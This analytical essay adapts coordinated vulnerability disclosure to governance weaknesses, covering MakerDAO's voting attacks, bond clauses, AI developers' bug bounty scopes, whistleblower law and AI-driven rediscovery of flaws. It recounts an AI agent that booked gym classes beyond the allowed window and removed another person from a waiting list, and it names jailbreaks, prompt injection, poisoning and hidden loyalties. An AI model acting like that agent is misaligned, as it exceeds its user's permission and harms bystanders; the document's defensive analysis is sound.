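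Contracts are also weak because the defence department answers to the president, who may prefer robots that obey him. Congress could make the remedies a condition of funding for automated weapons, and could do so before any president had such weapons to lose. Developers could refuse to sell systems without these protections, although a rival might then take the contract.

### Secrecy and civilian oversight

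Armed forces have better reasons for secrecy than most institutions. Under Swire's model, a minefield map should stay secret, and so should the details of a vulnerability in a missile. A foreign enemy could use either at once, while the public could do nothing to help. GAO's combination of a vague public report and a detailed classified briefing suits this kind of flaw.

The argument for secrecy is weaker for the rules of command. A foreign state usually cannot exploit the fact that a president needs nobody's approval for an order, because it cannot give the order. The people who can exploit it are the president and those close to him, who can already read the rules. Secrecy would mainly hide the weakness from legislators, judges and voters. The case for publishing is even stronger if there is a real chance that the recipient of a private report would exploit the weakness.

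Some details of command need protection. An enemy who knew exactly how officers confirm an order might try to forge one or prevent a real one from arriving. Doubts about whether forces would obey could also weaken deterrence. But a government can publish who may give an order, who else must agree and what an automated system should do if the order is illegal, without revealing the codes or equipment involved.

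Legislators need at least that much to decide whether to pay for automated forces, and a classified briefing alone would leave them unable to explain the decision to voters. The people in the chain of command need it too, because a soldier can refuse an illegal order only if he knows which orders are illegal. Engineers also need somebody to have written those rules down before they can build a machine that refuses illegal orders.

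## Does the model fit companies, including AI developers?

Six conditions make coordinated disclosure work for software, and companies seem to meet several that constitutions don't. A company's board can change many of the company's rules at a single meeting, without a referendum or presidential signature, and can usually discuss the change in private.

Companies rarely publish their own governance problems, so it is hard to test whether the model fits them. MakerDAO, a financial service that does much of its governing in public, is an exception. Between April 2019 and February 2020 it received three warnings about its voting system, two private and one public.

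### Three warnings to MakerDAO

MakerDAO is a lending service on Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain and that can run programs. Users deposit ether, Ethereum's currency, as collateral and borrow Dai, a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. People who hold a token called MKR take the place of a board and vote in proportion to the tokens they lock up. The Maker Foundation's engineers worked on the system but could not change its rules without a vote.

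Voting never closes, so holders can move their tokens to another proposal at any time. A proposal wins once it has more tokens behind it than the current rules have. The winning proposal is a program with power over the collateral, so a malicious one could transfer the collateral to its author.

#### A bug in the ballot

The security firm OpenZeppelin (2019) found a vulnerability in the voting program while auditing code for the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A voter could support either a written list of proposals or a short code standing for a list, but the program did not check that anyone had registered the list behind the code. An attacker could vote with an unregistered code, which added nothing to any total, and wait for other people to support the same proposals. If the attacker then moved their vote to other proposals, the program would subtract votes it had never counted. This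 would erase genuine votes and leave some of the people who had cast them unable to get their tokens back.

OpenZeppelin told the Maker team about the flaw on 26 April 2019. The team had a plan by 30 April and a corrected program by 2 May, which OpenZeppelin checked. On 6 May both announced that a flaw existed, because holders had to move their tokens to the new program themselves. OpenZeppelin withheld the technical details until 9 May, when only about 50 users still had to move their tokens. The process took 13 days, with over $100 million locked in the faulty program.

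This was an ordinary programming mistake. Nobody at Maker had chosen it or had a reason to defend it.

#### A delay of zero seconds

MakerDAO launched a new version of its system on 18 November 2019. It included a delay between a proposal winning and taking effect, meant to give holders time to stop a malicious one, but the delay was set to zero seconds. Although this was a number in a program, it was an institutional weakness rather than a vulnerability, because the program did what its designers intended.

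Mariano Conti, who was in charge of MakerDAO's programs on Ethereum, explained that any delay would also hold up urgent repairs, and that the engineers thought a bug in the new system was much more likely than an attack through voting (The Block, *MakerDAO stakeholders vote down security proposal to address ETH collateral risk*, 2020).

On 9 December Micah Zoltu, a freelance developer, published a post arguing that someone with about $20 million of MKR could win a vote and immediately take $340 million of collateral. According to The Next Web's *Dev says MakerDAO attackers could turn $20M in Ethereum into $340M* (2019), he said Maker had known about the problem since before the launch and had chosen not to fix it. A private report would therefore have told the Foundation nothing new, and Zoltu said he did not think it would be responsible to stay quiet.

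Zoltu also pointed out that the Foundation held enough MKR to carry out the attack itself, and that the investment firm a16z had enough to do it more slowly. According to CoinDesk's *Developer Flags Big-Money Loophole for Stealing All the ETH in MakerDAO*, the Foundation replied that anyone buying that many tokens would drive up the price, and that the few investors who already had them would probably lose more on their other holdings than they stole. Joey Krug, an investor who had been briefed on the problem, agreed that these large holders were probably well-intentioned, but said "we can't assume it for sure."

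The Foundation responded the same day with a poll on raising the delay to 24 hours. The Block's *MakerDAO proposes new security feature to prevent losing all its collateral* (2019) reports that the Foundation had always planned a delay, but first wanted holders to agree on which routine changes should be exempt. The Foundation said in MakerDAO's *Governance Polls* that it had brought the vote forward because publicity had made an attack more likely.

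Token holders also defended the system without waiting for the vote. Within a day of the post, the number of tokens supporting the current rules rose from about 75,000 to about 160,000, which roughly doubled the number an attacker would need. One holder, who could have carried out the attack alone, supplied about 66,000 of those tokens and withdrew them about a month later.

The binding vote opened on 13 December and failed. Conti thought it had come close to passing, and blamed the approaching holidays and some holders who agreed with the zero delay once they understood the reason for it. Full disclosure had put the repair on the ballot within hours, but the people with the authority to make it did not approve it.

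#### Borrowed votes

On 7 February 2020 researchers at Imperial College London privately told Maker that they had studied whether the attack was feasible. They spoke with the team on 14 February and sent a draft of their paper on 17 February. The next day they warned that flash loans made the danger worse. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction, which the network cancels entirely if the repayment fails. An attacker could in principle borrow the votes, take Maker's collateral and repay the loan for about $15 in fees, but the lending pools did not yet hold enough money for this.

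Gudgeon, Perez and colleagues recount in *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* that Maker announced on 21 February that it had activated a 24-hour delay. They had approached the Maker team only two weeks earlier.

It is hard to say how much credit their report deserves. *Episode 74*, the notes of a public call among MakerDAO's voters and staff on 20 February, describes two other causes, a recent flash-loan attack on another lending service and a thread on MakerDAO's forum that had revived the question. Conti did not consider the matter an emergency, and Wouter Kampmann, the Foundation's head of engineering, wanted a vote that week to keep it from becoming one. The basic weakness had also been public since Zoltu's post, and only the new analysis was under embargo.

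| Warning | First response | Repair | Time from warning to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin's private report, 26 April 2019 | Plan within 4 days | Corrected program, announced 6 May | 10 days |
| Zoltu's public post, 9 December 2019 | Poll the same day, then a failed vote | 24-hour delay, 21 February 2020 | 74 days |
| Imperial College's private report, 7 February 2020 | Call after 7 days | The same 24-hour delay | 14 days |

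Even the slowest of these repairs took less than 90 days, while the constitutional ones took years, which supports the idea that companies can act quickly. But private reporting doesn't explain the differences in speed very well. Everyone agreed that the voting bug was a mistake, whereas the zero delay was a trade-off that holders accepted until new evidence changed their minds.

#### Repairs that voters cannot read

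At MakerDAO, as in parliaments, a public proposal can reveal the weakness it would repair. Its engineers had designed what they called a "dark fix". Token holders would vote on a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the new program, without seeing the program. Trusted parties who had read the program would publicly vouch for that fingerprint.

Participants in the February call could not settle who those parties should be. They considered large holders, insured corporations and well-known figures in the field. Restricting what a dark fix could change would make it safer, but the restriction itself might show attackers where to look. An ordinary board avoids this problem by voting in private. In either case, the people affected by the change have to trust insiders, which doesn't protect them if the insiders are the threat.

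#### The weakness returns

The 24-hour delay did not last. During a market crash in March 2020, MakerDAO's *Executive Vote* (2020) proposed cutting it to four hours so that the service could react faster. That October, somebody used MKR from a flash loan to help pass a proposal. The proposal might have passed anyway, but borrowed tokens had now been used in a real vote. Holders raised the delay from 12 hours to 72, according to MakerDAO's *Maker DsChief 1.2 Governance Security Update Requires MKR Holder Actions* (2020). In December they began voting on a more basic repair, which would block flash-loan votes by preventing anyone from locking tokens, voting and withdrawing them all in one step.

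In February 2025 the service, by then renamed Sky, held a vote on an emergency measure to cut the delay from 30 hours to 18. Sky's *Out-of-Schedule Executive Vote* (2025) states that the purpose was to protect Sky from governance attacks. The measure, which passed, also let holders borrow much more against their MKR. Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* describes the dispute that followed. Sky's founder, Rune Christensen, said he was preventing a takeover by a group of investors. An activist investor known as PaperImperium replied that Christensen had moved his own debts to the service, "where his collateral can vote".

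A short delay was the weakness in 2019, but in 2025 the founder's side presented a shorter one as a defence. Whether a short delay is a weakness or a defence depends on whether the threat comes from outsiders or from the people in charge. Because a company can repair its rules easily, its leaders can also easily undo the repair.

### The clause that lawyers left alone

MKR holders stood to lose their own money if an attack succeeded. Lawyers who write government bond contracts usually have none of their own money at risk, and they left a known weakness in place for well over a decade.

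Bond lawyers mostly reuse the wording of earlier contracts. The pari passu clause (Latin for "on equal footing") has been in these contracts since the late 1800s. *Lawyers, Humility, and LLMs* compares the clause's history to that of an unpatched software flaw, and notes that by the late 1990s leading practitioners were suggesting that nobody knew what the clause meant.

In 2000 the investment fund Elliott Associates, which owned old Peruvian debt, argued that the clause required Peru to pay Elliott proportionally whenever it paid its other creditors. *Boilerplate and Contract Interpretation* (2017) traces this reading to a statement that the law professor Andreas Lowenfeld prepared for the case. Belgian courts blocked a payment that Peru was about to make to other bondholders, and Peru paid Elliott in full to avoid defaulting.

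Most specialists thought the reading was wrong. It was also dangerous for any country in financial trouble, because a creditor who refused a settlement could now hold up payments to everyone who had accepted. The lawyers could have ruled out this reading in new contracts with a few words, but in a large majority of deals after the ruling, nobody tried, as Adams (2014) points out in *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting*. American courts later adopted the same reading in the multi-billion-dollar NML case.

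*Lawyers, Humility, and LLMs* dates the first rewriting to 2016. The change probably began a little earlier, because the IMF's *Third Progress Report on Inclusion of Enhanced Contractual Provisions* (2017) records that in October 2014 the fund's board endorsed a clause explicitly excluding proportional payment. By either date, lawyers had known about the ruling for at least 14 years.

Legal theory predicts that lawyers will correct standard wording after a court misreads it, to protect their clients. *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (Gulati and Scott, 2013) shows that they often don't. Gulati and Scott asked the lawyers why they had not acted, and Adams found the answers unconvincing. Probably no individual lawyer gained much by going first. The first to act had to spend time on the change and admit that the profession had been copying a sentence it did not understand, while the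 losses from leaving it alone would fall on a borrowing country years later. In the economic model of software disclosure, these lawyers resemble a vendor with a λ close to zero, which no deadline would make act.

New wording also does nothing for bonds that investors already hold, so each year of delay added contracts that were much harder to repair.

AI companies could also have too little incentive to fix their weaknesses. A board may be able to fix one in an afternoon, but most of the harm from an AI-enabled seizure of power would fall on people outside the company. The directors might have little to gain personally from raising the subject with a successful chief executive.

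### What AI developers' disclosure policies accept

Many AI companies already invite outsiders to report flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products. About 40% paid rewards for reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, 8% gave only a contact address, and 36% had no public channel. Only 18% mentioned flaws specific to AI. Among the companies that build the underlying models, 48% mentioned such flaws and only 8% lacked a channel.

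The policies are most likely to accept reports of familiar security failures, such as one customer seeing another's data, and least likely to accept reports about a model's output. The table gives the number of times policies explicitly accepted or excluded some of the main types of report.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
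| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Corrupting the data that a model learns from | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden instructions that hijack a model | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Talking a model out of its safety rules (jailbreaking) | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up answers (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Companies exclude jailbreaks and false answers partly because they cannot repair them one at a time. Google's policy says that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible, and OpenAI's says that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate flaws "that can be fixed directly". OpenAI accepts reports of these problems through another channel but does not pay for them. Anthropic, however, expanded its bounty scheme to cover ways around its models' safeguards.

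These exclusions are reasonable because a bounty scheme has to pay for something an engineer can check and fix. They also show that a developer can be bad at fixing flaws in its own product. Someone who finds a new way to jailbreak a model may have an obvious place to report it and still not get it fixed.

None of the 17 types of AI flaw that Piao and colleagues name concerns a company's own governance. They studied AI-specific wording in policies up to August 2025, so they could have missed a general invitation to report such weaknesses, and companies may have changed their policies since. But the gap follows from how security teams define a flaw. A report that an outsider had gained access to an unreleased model would be in scope, but if a chief executive could use the same model without anyone keeping a record, a security team might see no breach, because the company had given him permission.

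Hidden loyalties fall between the two. A finder could report one as corrupted training data, and most policies that mention corrupted training data accept reports of it. The developer would have good reason to investigate if a rival had planted the loyalty, but if the chief executive had ordered it, the report would go to people who work for him.

Legal protection for finders is also uneven. Among policies that mention AI flaws, 67% include a safe harbour, compared with 18% of other policies. Even a safe harbour for people who test a product may not protect an employee who notices that nobody reviews how the founder uses the company's best model.

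### Telling someone outside the company

#### Whistleblower protection in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks at developers of the most advanced models. Their employers may not punish them for reporting serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company who can investigate.

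Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least every three months, but it does not have to show a report to an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. That exception is well suited to threats from a company's own leaders, although an accused chief executive with allies on the board might still hear of the report.

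The Act's definition of danger is a bigger limitation. The Act protects reports about "catastrophic risk", meaning an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. A model would also have to contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A chief executive's unmonitored access to a model does not clearly fit any of these.

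An employee would have a stronger claim to legal protection if the company had promised to monitor that access in the safety framework the Act requires it to publish. Breaking the framework can breach the Act, and the law also protects reports of breaches. Including a governance rule in the published framework therefore makes it safer for staff to report violations of that rule.

#### Whistleblower protection in the European Union

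The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects more people, including contractors, shareholders and former staff. They can report breaches of EU law in many fields to the company or directly to a public authority, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of its own rules.

The directive also comes close to coordinated disclosure. It protects a whistleblower who goes public after reporting to an authority and seeing no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. It also allows immediate publication when the danger to the public is imminent, or when an authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer. This is the strongest existing channel against a company's leaders, because they cannot keep the matter from becoming public simply by ignoring the report.

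But the directive applies to breaches of law, or conduct that defeats the law's purpose. A company charter that gives one founder too much power may break no rule. Major Hering didn't accuse anyone of breaking a rule either when he asked about launch orders. The directive also works through the national laws of EU members, so it probably offers little to an employee in San Francisco.

#### Auditors and embedded evaluators

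An outside auditor could check who has access to the most capable models, whether anyone can switch off record-keeping, and who can change what a model learns. It could then recommend fixes before anyone has done anything wrong.

An audit's independence depends on who hires the auditor. If the chief executive chooses the auditor and sets the scope, he can leave his own powers out of the audit. An auditor who reported to independent directors or a regulator would be harder for him to influence. California's Act requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any.

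On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators who are on site every day could notice things that a visiting auditor would miss, such as a new model that only a few executives are allowed to use. A worried employee would also find them easier to approach than an attorney general. But their access depends on voluntary promises by the leaders they would need to watch. A leader planning to seize power could restrict that access or end it.

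They would be a much better safeguard if another organisation employed them and their contract let them tell a regulator and the public as soon as the company restricted their access. A leader could still remove them, but could not keep the removal secret.

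## Is confidentiality worth anything if AI can find the weaknesses?

An embargo keeps a flaw from attackers only until they find it themselves. When a second party independently finds the same flaw, this is called rediscovery. Faster rediscovery makes *k*, the chance that attackers already know of the weakness, rise faster during an embargo. Rediscovery matters even more for institutions than for software, because a rate that is harmless over three months can ruin an embargo that has to last for years.

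### How often did two people find the same flaw?

In 2017, two research teams published very different estimates of how quickly outsiders discover software flaws that someone else has kept secret. One team, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied a private collection of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the vendor does not yet know about. According to CyberScoop, the team estimated that outsiders discover 0.87% of such a collection within 90 days, about 5.7% within a year and 40% within 14 years.

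In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied records of 2,679 mostly severe flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption software OpenSSL. Two different parties had reported 12.7% of these flaws before the public knew of them. The rate ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android, where 13.9% of the flaws had a second report within a month of the first.

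The teams counted different things. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a talk on the RAND study she led, Ablon defines a collision as a flaw that someone else independently discovers and discloses. That leaves out anyone who found a flaw and told nobody. Herr and colleagues counted any flaw reported by two parties, even if one was Google's automated testing system.

The flaws were different too. Many people hunt for bugs in popular browsers and phones, often for a reward, whereas a flaw that stays in a private collection for years is probably hard to find. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, gave Herr and colleagues figures consistent with this. It received duplicate reports for 16.9% of the most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one severity level lower.

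Neither estimate is very solid. Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted in *What You See Is What You Get* that their first version had counted duplicates that Google's testing system generated automatically. The rates of 15% to 20% in The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* came from that version. Records can also miss real duplicates. Two teams found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one.

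Still, both studies suggest that a 90-day embargo usually held. Even in Android, almost four flaws in five never got a second report.

### Duplicates within days

Willy Tarreau helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In *Significant raise of reports* (2026), he wrote that the kernel's security team had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Over the next year this rose to about ten a week, and the increase was all "AI slop", worthless AI-generated reports. By March 2026 the team was getting five to ten reports a day, and most were correct. It was also getting duplicate reports daily, which had never happened before.

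If that means roughly one duplicate a day, 10% to 20% of reports were duplicates, a share no higher than Android's a decade ago. The clearer change is in how quickly duplicates arrive. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another kernel developer, said different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Lang (2026), who works on encryption at Red Hat, saw the same thing during embargoes.

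In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" on the kernel's private security mailing list, as Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports. According to new kernel documentation quoted there, when a bug is found with AI, several researchers often find it on the same day.

That spring Hyunwoo Kim reported a serious kernel flaw, later called Dirty Frag. The developers fixed it in public code but agreed not to reveal for a few days why the fix mattered. Jeff Kaufman recounts in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) that Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the flaw nine hours after Kim.

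The embargo ended because of another researcher, not Chen's report. That researcher spotted the public fix, worked out its purpose and, according to Rants of a deranged squirrel's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, published a working exploit five days before the agreed date. The same blog points out that such failures are much older than AI. In 2009, at least six parties independently found the same Windows flaw.

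AI also makes it easier to recognise a fix. Kaufman showed the fix to three AI models, and all three identified it as a security repair. When he showed them only the changed code, without the surrounding explanation, one classified it as definitely a security repair, one as probably and one as probably not. He ran each test once and warned readers not to put much weight on the results.

### Shorter embargoes or none

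On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, asked the public mailing list oss-security whether embargoes still made sense. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), he said he was tempted to assume that if one person had found a flaw with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, anyone else could easily find it too.

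Bachmeyer (2026) agreed, and argued that keeping a flaw secret takes work that may achieve nothing if someone else runs the same tool. An honest person would send a duplicate report, but a dishonest one would attack while the maintainers were still observing the embargo. Tarreau (2026) said he was increasingly treating such flaws as already public.

Stanley also had practical reasons. His team was handling so many private reports that it was accidentally breaking embargoes. Developers were also using public AI services to write fixes for secret flaws, and the companies running those services might train later models on what the developers typed. Making reports public on arrival would let many more people help with the repairs.

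Colleagues gave Stanley several arguments for keeping the existing practice. Some business contracts forbid an AI provider from learning from a customer's prompts. New data took about six months to reach a public model, longer than OpenStack's maximum embargo of 90 days. And searching with AI still takes time and money, so a flaw that someone else could find may go unfound. Stanley eventually advised his colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary.

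ROI AI (2026), a company that had reported about a dozen flaws to OpenStack, thought people were exaggerating the problem of duplicate reports, and noted that Stanley had not called any of its own reports invalid or duplicate. The company has an interest in developers taking AI-found flaws seriously, and a dozen reports to one project prove little. It also objected that OpenStack had made one of its serious findings public, and said it would not have reported the flaw if it had known this would happen. If fixers publish everything at once, some finders may stop reporting flaws to them.

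Projects disagree about whether to keep AI-detected bugs private. According to Tom's Hardware, Torvalds called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret" and thought a private list was the wrong place for them. Kernel embargoes were already short. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* allows developers to hold back a finished fix for no more than seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

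GNOME (2026), which makes desktop software for Linux, cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from August 2026. It rejected immediate publication as extreme and unkind to maintainers. Its maintainers usually fixed a flaw within three weeks or not at all, so the last two months of the old embargo had achieved little even before AI. *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a developer, Sebastian Pipping, who hoped other projects would not copy the change.

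The growing number of reports makes secrecy harder to keep, and it also strains the people who coordinate disclosure. The number of GNOME flaws with a public identifier rose from 13 in 2023 to 141 in the first nine months of 2026, and GNOME (2026) later attributed the rise mainly to AI. The only person tracking GNOME's reports had grown tired of the job and planned to stop taking new reports in November, with no apparent successor.

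These accounts make a good case for shorter embargoes but a weaker one for no embargo, because almost all the duplicates that maintainers see come from people who report flaws. Attackers can use the same tools, but nobody has counted how often they find the same flaws first. Publishing a flaw immediately ensures that attackers know about it, and a maintainer who needs two weeks to repair it can still benefit from two weeks of secrecy.

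*Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed about 972 flaws in September 2026, up from 570 in July, which was a record at the time. Schneier considers this a case of AI helping defenders more than attackers. He expects the monthly number to keep rising and then fall as the flaws run out, but he does not guess when.

### From software to rules

In *AI Genie in the Wild*, posted in August 2026, Schneier concluded that AI will find and exploit any weakness "in anything", not just in software. He retells the story of an Australian who asked an AI agent to book his gym classes. The agent found a way to book weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. When the man asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list, it tested the idea by removing the person in first place.

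The gym had a flaw in its software, but the rule the agent got around, that people wait their turn, was a social one. Laws are rules too, and legislatures fix them far more slowly than Microsoft fixes Windows. If each month AI found even one gap in a country's laws for every hundred flaws Microsoft fixed in September, the legislature would have about ten a month to close. Reforming the Electoral Count Act alone took more than three years from the last clear warning. Schneier predicts that the flaws will run out, but that depends on somebody fixing them, and a legislature would probably fall further behind, partly because it keeps passing new laws with new gaps.

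#### What counts as a legal zero-day

Sadler and Sherburn set five conditions for a legal zero-day:

1. Someone has made a new discovery about how a law works, or how several laws interact.
2. The discovery takes effect immediately, without a lawsuit, a long legal process or an official's decision.
3. It comes from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new law or government order does not count.
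4. It seriously disrupts government, regulation or another part of society.
5. It takes weeks or months to put right.

Besides the dispute over Australian politicians' citizenship, they cite New Zealand's 2013 discovery that officials had been administering oaths of office incorrectly, which invalidated numerous appointments. They infer that many more such flaws exist, because people keep finding them without spending much time or searching systematically.

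The third condition excludes misuse by the government itself. A president who stretches the Insurrection Act is using his own office, and so is a parliamentary chair who reads an unclear rule in his party's favour. Most of the weaknesses that matter for an AI-enabled seizure of power are therefore not legal zero-days. But a plotter could use a legal zero-day against the people who might stop him, for example by paralysing a regulator at a critical moment. Finding either kind of weakness also takes much the same skill in following definitions and cross-references through long statutes.

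#### A test with planted flaws

Sadler and Sherburn tested this skill in August 2025. Volunteer lawyers took real statutes on subjects such as food safety, copyright and citizenship, and made small changes that looked harmless but broke something important. In one puzzle, a lawyer narrowed a few definitions. Each still matched the ordinary meaning of the word, but the changes legalized conduct that the statute was supposed to forbid. Each puzzle took a lawyer three to ten hours to prepare.

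Six AI models received the original and the altered text and had to find the serious problem and explain why it mattered. Another AI system compared their answers with the lawyer's. It agreed with lawyers on all 25 answers that they had also marked.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 10%. Its 95% margin of error was 13.5 percentage points, so its true ability on such puzzles could have been close to zero or above 20%. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.7%, and the other four models scored between 1.9% and 5.2%. The margins of error overlap too much to rank the models reliably.

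The puzzles were in some ways easier than finding flaws in real law. The lawyers had shortened the statutes, and a model could compare the altered text with the original, whereas someone looking for a natural flaw has no correct version to compare. The puzzles were harder in one way, because a model got no credit for finding a genuine flaw other than the expected one.

The scores are outdated, because all six models are from April and May 2025, when most of the AI reports sent to the Linux kernel team were worthless. Less than a year later, most of the reports it received were correct. AI's legal skill may not have improved as quickly, but a low score from 2025 is no reason to assume that a gap is safe today.

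Legal weaknesses are harder to verify than software ones. Someone who finds a software flaw can run the attack on a test computer to see whether it works, and the kernel team rejects any report it cannot reproduce. There is no similar way to test whether a court would accept a clever reading of a statute, or whether officials would obey it. AI could produce hundreds of plausible loopholes, most of them wrong, and someone would have to pay lawyers to sort through them. This slows attackers as well as defenders, although a leader already in office can sometimes test a reading by acting on it and seeing who objects.

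### Checking bills before they pass

Models can use the same skill to find gaps before a law exists. In their test, Sadler and Sherburn instructed each model to act as a reviewer for Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the federal government's bills, and to find loopholes before the law took effect.

A gap in a law is much easier to repair while the law is still a bill. Nobody can exploit the gap until the bill passes, and the drafter can often close it by changing a sentence. The finder can also publish it without an embargo, because attackers can't use it yet.

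Duplicate discoveries are a problem for embargoes, but they help when a bill is being drafted. If people with the same tool tend to find the same flaws, a drafter who runs the models that attackers are likely to use will find many of the gaps that attackers would find. Once the bill is public, opposition members and journalists can run the same check. If they find a gap that the government wanted, the government would have to defend it in debate.

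After the law has passed, a better model may find weaknesses that the first check missed, so drafters would need to repeat the check. False alarms could also waste a lot of their time, as worthless reports wasted the kernel team's time in 2025. And a majority can still vote for a gap it knows about.

Checking the laws already in force is harder. A government that used AI to check its entire statute book would end up with a secret stock of weaknesses, much like the NSA's stock of software flaws. It would be safer for a legislature's own staff to check one area of law at a time, so that they did not find gaps much faster than members could close them.

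### Obvious weaknesses

Steinbeis thinks most institutional weaknesses are obvious to anyone who looks for them. Keeping such weaknesses secret gave little protection even before AI, and it gives less now that AI can read the rules for people who would not have bothered to.

Publishing a weakness still carries risk. Schneier quotes someone who used a ballot-scanner flaw that had been public for nearly four years and lets people recover the order in which voters cast their ballots. That person gave a coding agent the original paper and two sets of official records, and could then analyse how people had voted in Georgia's May 2026 primary. Before AI, this would have taken more skill. A published weakness may therefore become more dangerous as more people get tools that can exploit it.

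Publishing a weakness in the limits on a leader's power does less harm, because an attacker must hold an office to exploit it, as well as know about it. Someone who finds an obvious weakness should normally publish it, perhaps after a few weeks to draft a fix.

A finder can check whether a weakness is obvious by giving a widely available model the relevant laws and asking for gaps, without saying where to look. If the model finds the weakness, other people's models probably will too. Saying where to look would make the test much easier. Rants of a deranged squirrel describes an experiment in which the company Aisle took flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found and gave the relevant pieces of code to small, cheap models. All eight spotted the main flaw, but someone had already picked out the right few lines from an enormous program, which is often most of the work of finding a flaw.

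### Obscure weaknesses

Other weaknesses appear only when someone combines several statutes, or a statute with a court ruling that few people remember. Confidentiality is still useful for these, though less so each year.

In the earlier example of a gap in a constitution, the repair took two years after publication and four years after a private report. Suppose no attacker knows of the gap at first, and the chance of one finding it is the same every year. The first row of the table uses RAND's yearly figure for software, and the other rates are invented.

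| Yearly chance that an attacker finds the gap | Chance of discovery in 90 days | Chance of discovery in four years | Expected years in which attackers know of the open gap, after a private report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 1% | 21% | 0.4 |
| 20% | 5% | 59% | 1.4 |
| 33% | 9% | 80% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 16% | 94% | 2.6 |

Publishing a weakness leaves it known but unfixed for two years, however likely others are to find it independently. A private report to an honest recipient is therefore better until the yearly chance of independent discovery reaches about a third. Even at that rate, nine times out of ten no one else would find a software flaw during a 90-day embargo. AI could make long embargoes on legal weaknesses useless while short software embargoes still worked reasonably well.

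Nobody knows the yearly chance that someone else will find a gap in a given law. It probably rises with each new model, so a finder who decided on secrecy last year should reconsider when a better model comes out. The way the finder discovered the gap also helps in estimating the chance. If a public chatbot found it in an afternoon, the chance is high. It is lower if the finder spent months in an archive that nobody has digitised, because a model has no text to search.

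AI also makes partial disclosure riskier. A reader given a vague warning about "a gap in emergency law" would once have needed weeks of work to find the gap. Now the same warning could help direct a model to the right part of the law, much as Aisle's models did well once they had the right code.

Finders could also reveal a weakness by using AI themselves. Dahlman (2026) took some comfort from the 14-day limit on embargoes for flaws shared through the private lists connected with oss-security, because new data takes much longer than that to reach a model. Stanley's colleagues estimated six months, but a legal embargo lasts far longer. A finder who pastes an unpublished weakness into a public chatbot for help with the wording may therefore be helping to train a model that explains it to someone else before the legislature has voted.

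Weaknesses that depend on unwritten facts are the hardest for outsiders to find with AI. No statute records which officials would refuse an order, or which safeguard exists only because one experienced clerk insists on it. But people inside the institution, including the leaders most able to exploit these weaknesses, may know such facts without using AI.

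## What procedure could someone who finds a weakness follow?

There does not seem to be a published procedure for reporting institutional weaknesses. But someone who finds a weakness could borrow from procedures that security specialists and AI researchers have designed for similar problems.

A good test case is the concern, already public, that no rule requires military AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Australian soldiers, for example, are not obliged to obey such orders, according to Law and the Future of War, a research programme at the University of Queensland. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that this safeguard disappears as AI replaces people.

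Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* explains that international law applies whatever technology an army uses, so an unlawful attack is still unlawful when a machine carries it out. The remaining gap is that banning the attack does not require anyone to build a machine that refuses to carry it out.

### Designs to borrow from

CERT/CC has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988, so its advice rests on the most experience. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a case similar to finding a constitutional weakness. Attackers could make a very common type of AI model misclassify its inputs, but CERT/CC could not work out whom to tell, because the inventors of the training method did not run the affected systems and it was hard to find out who did.

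*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts coordinated disclosure to dangerous abilities of AI models, such as breaking into power grids. Often nobody can patch such an ability, so the paper's proposed coordinator passes reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can prepare for it. In one invented scenario, a developer reports a model's hacking skill before release, and government agencies use the model to find and fix flaws in infrastructure. When a rival state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. The US reporting requirement that the paper proposed strengthening came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

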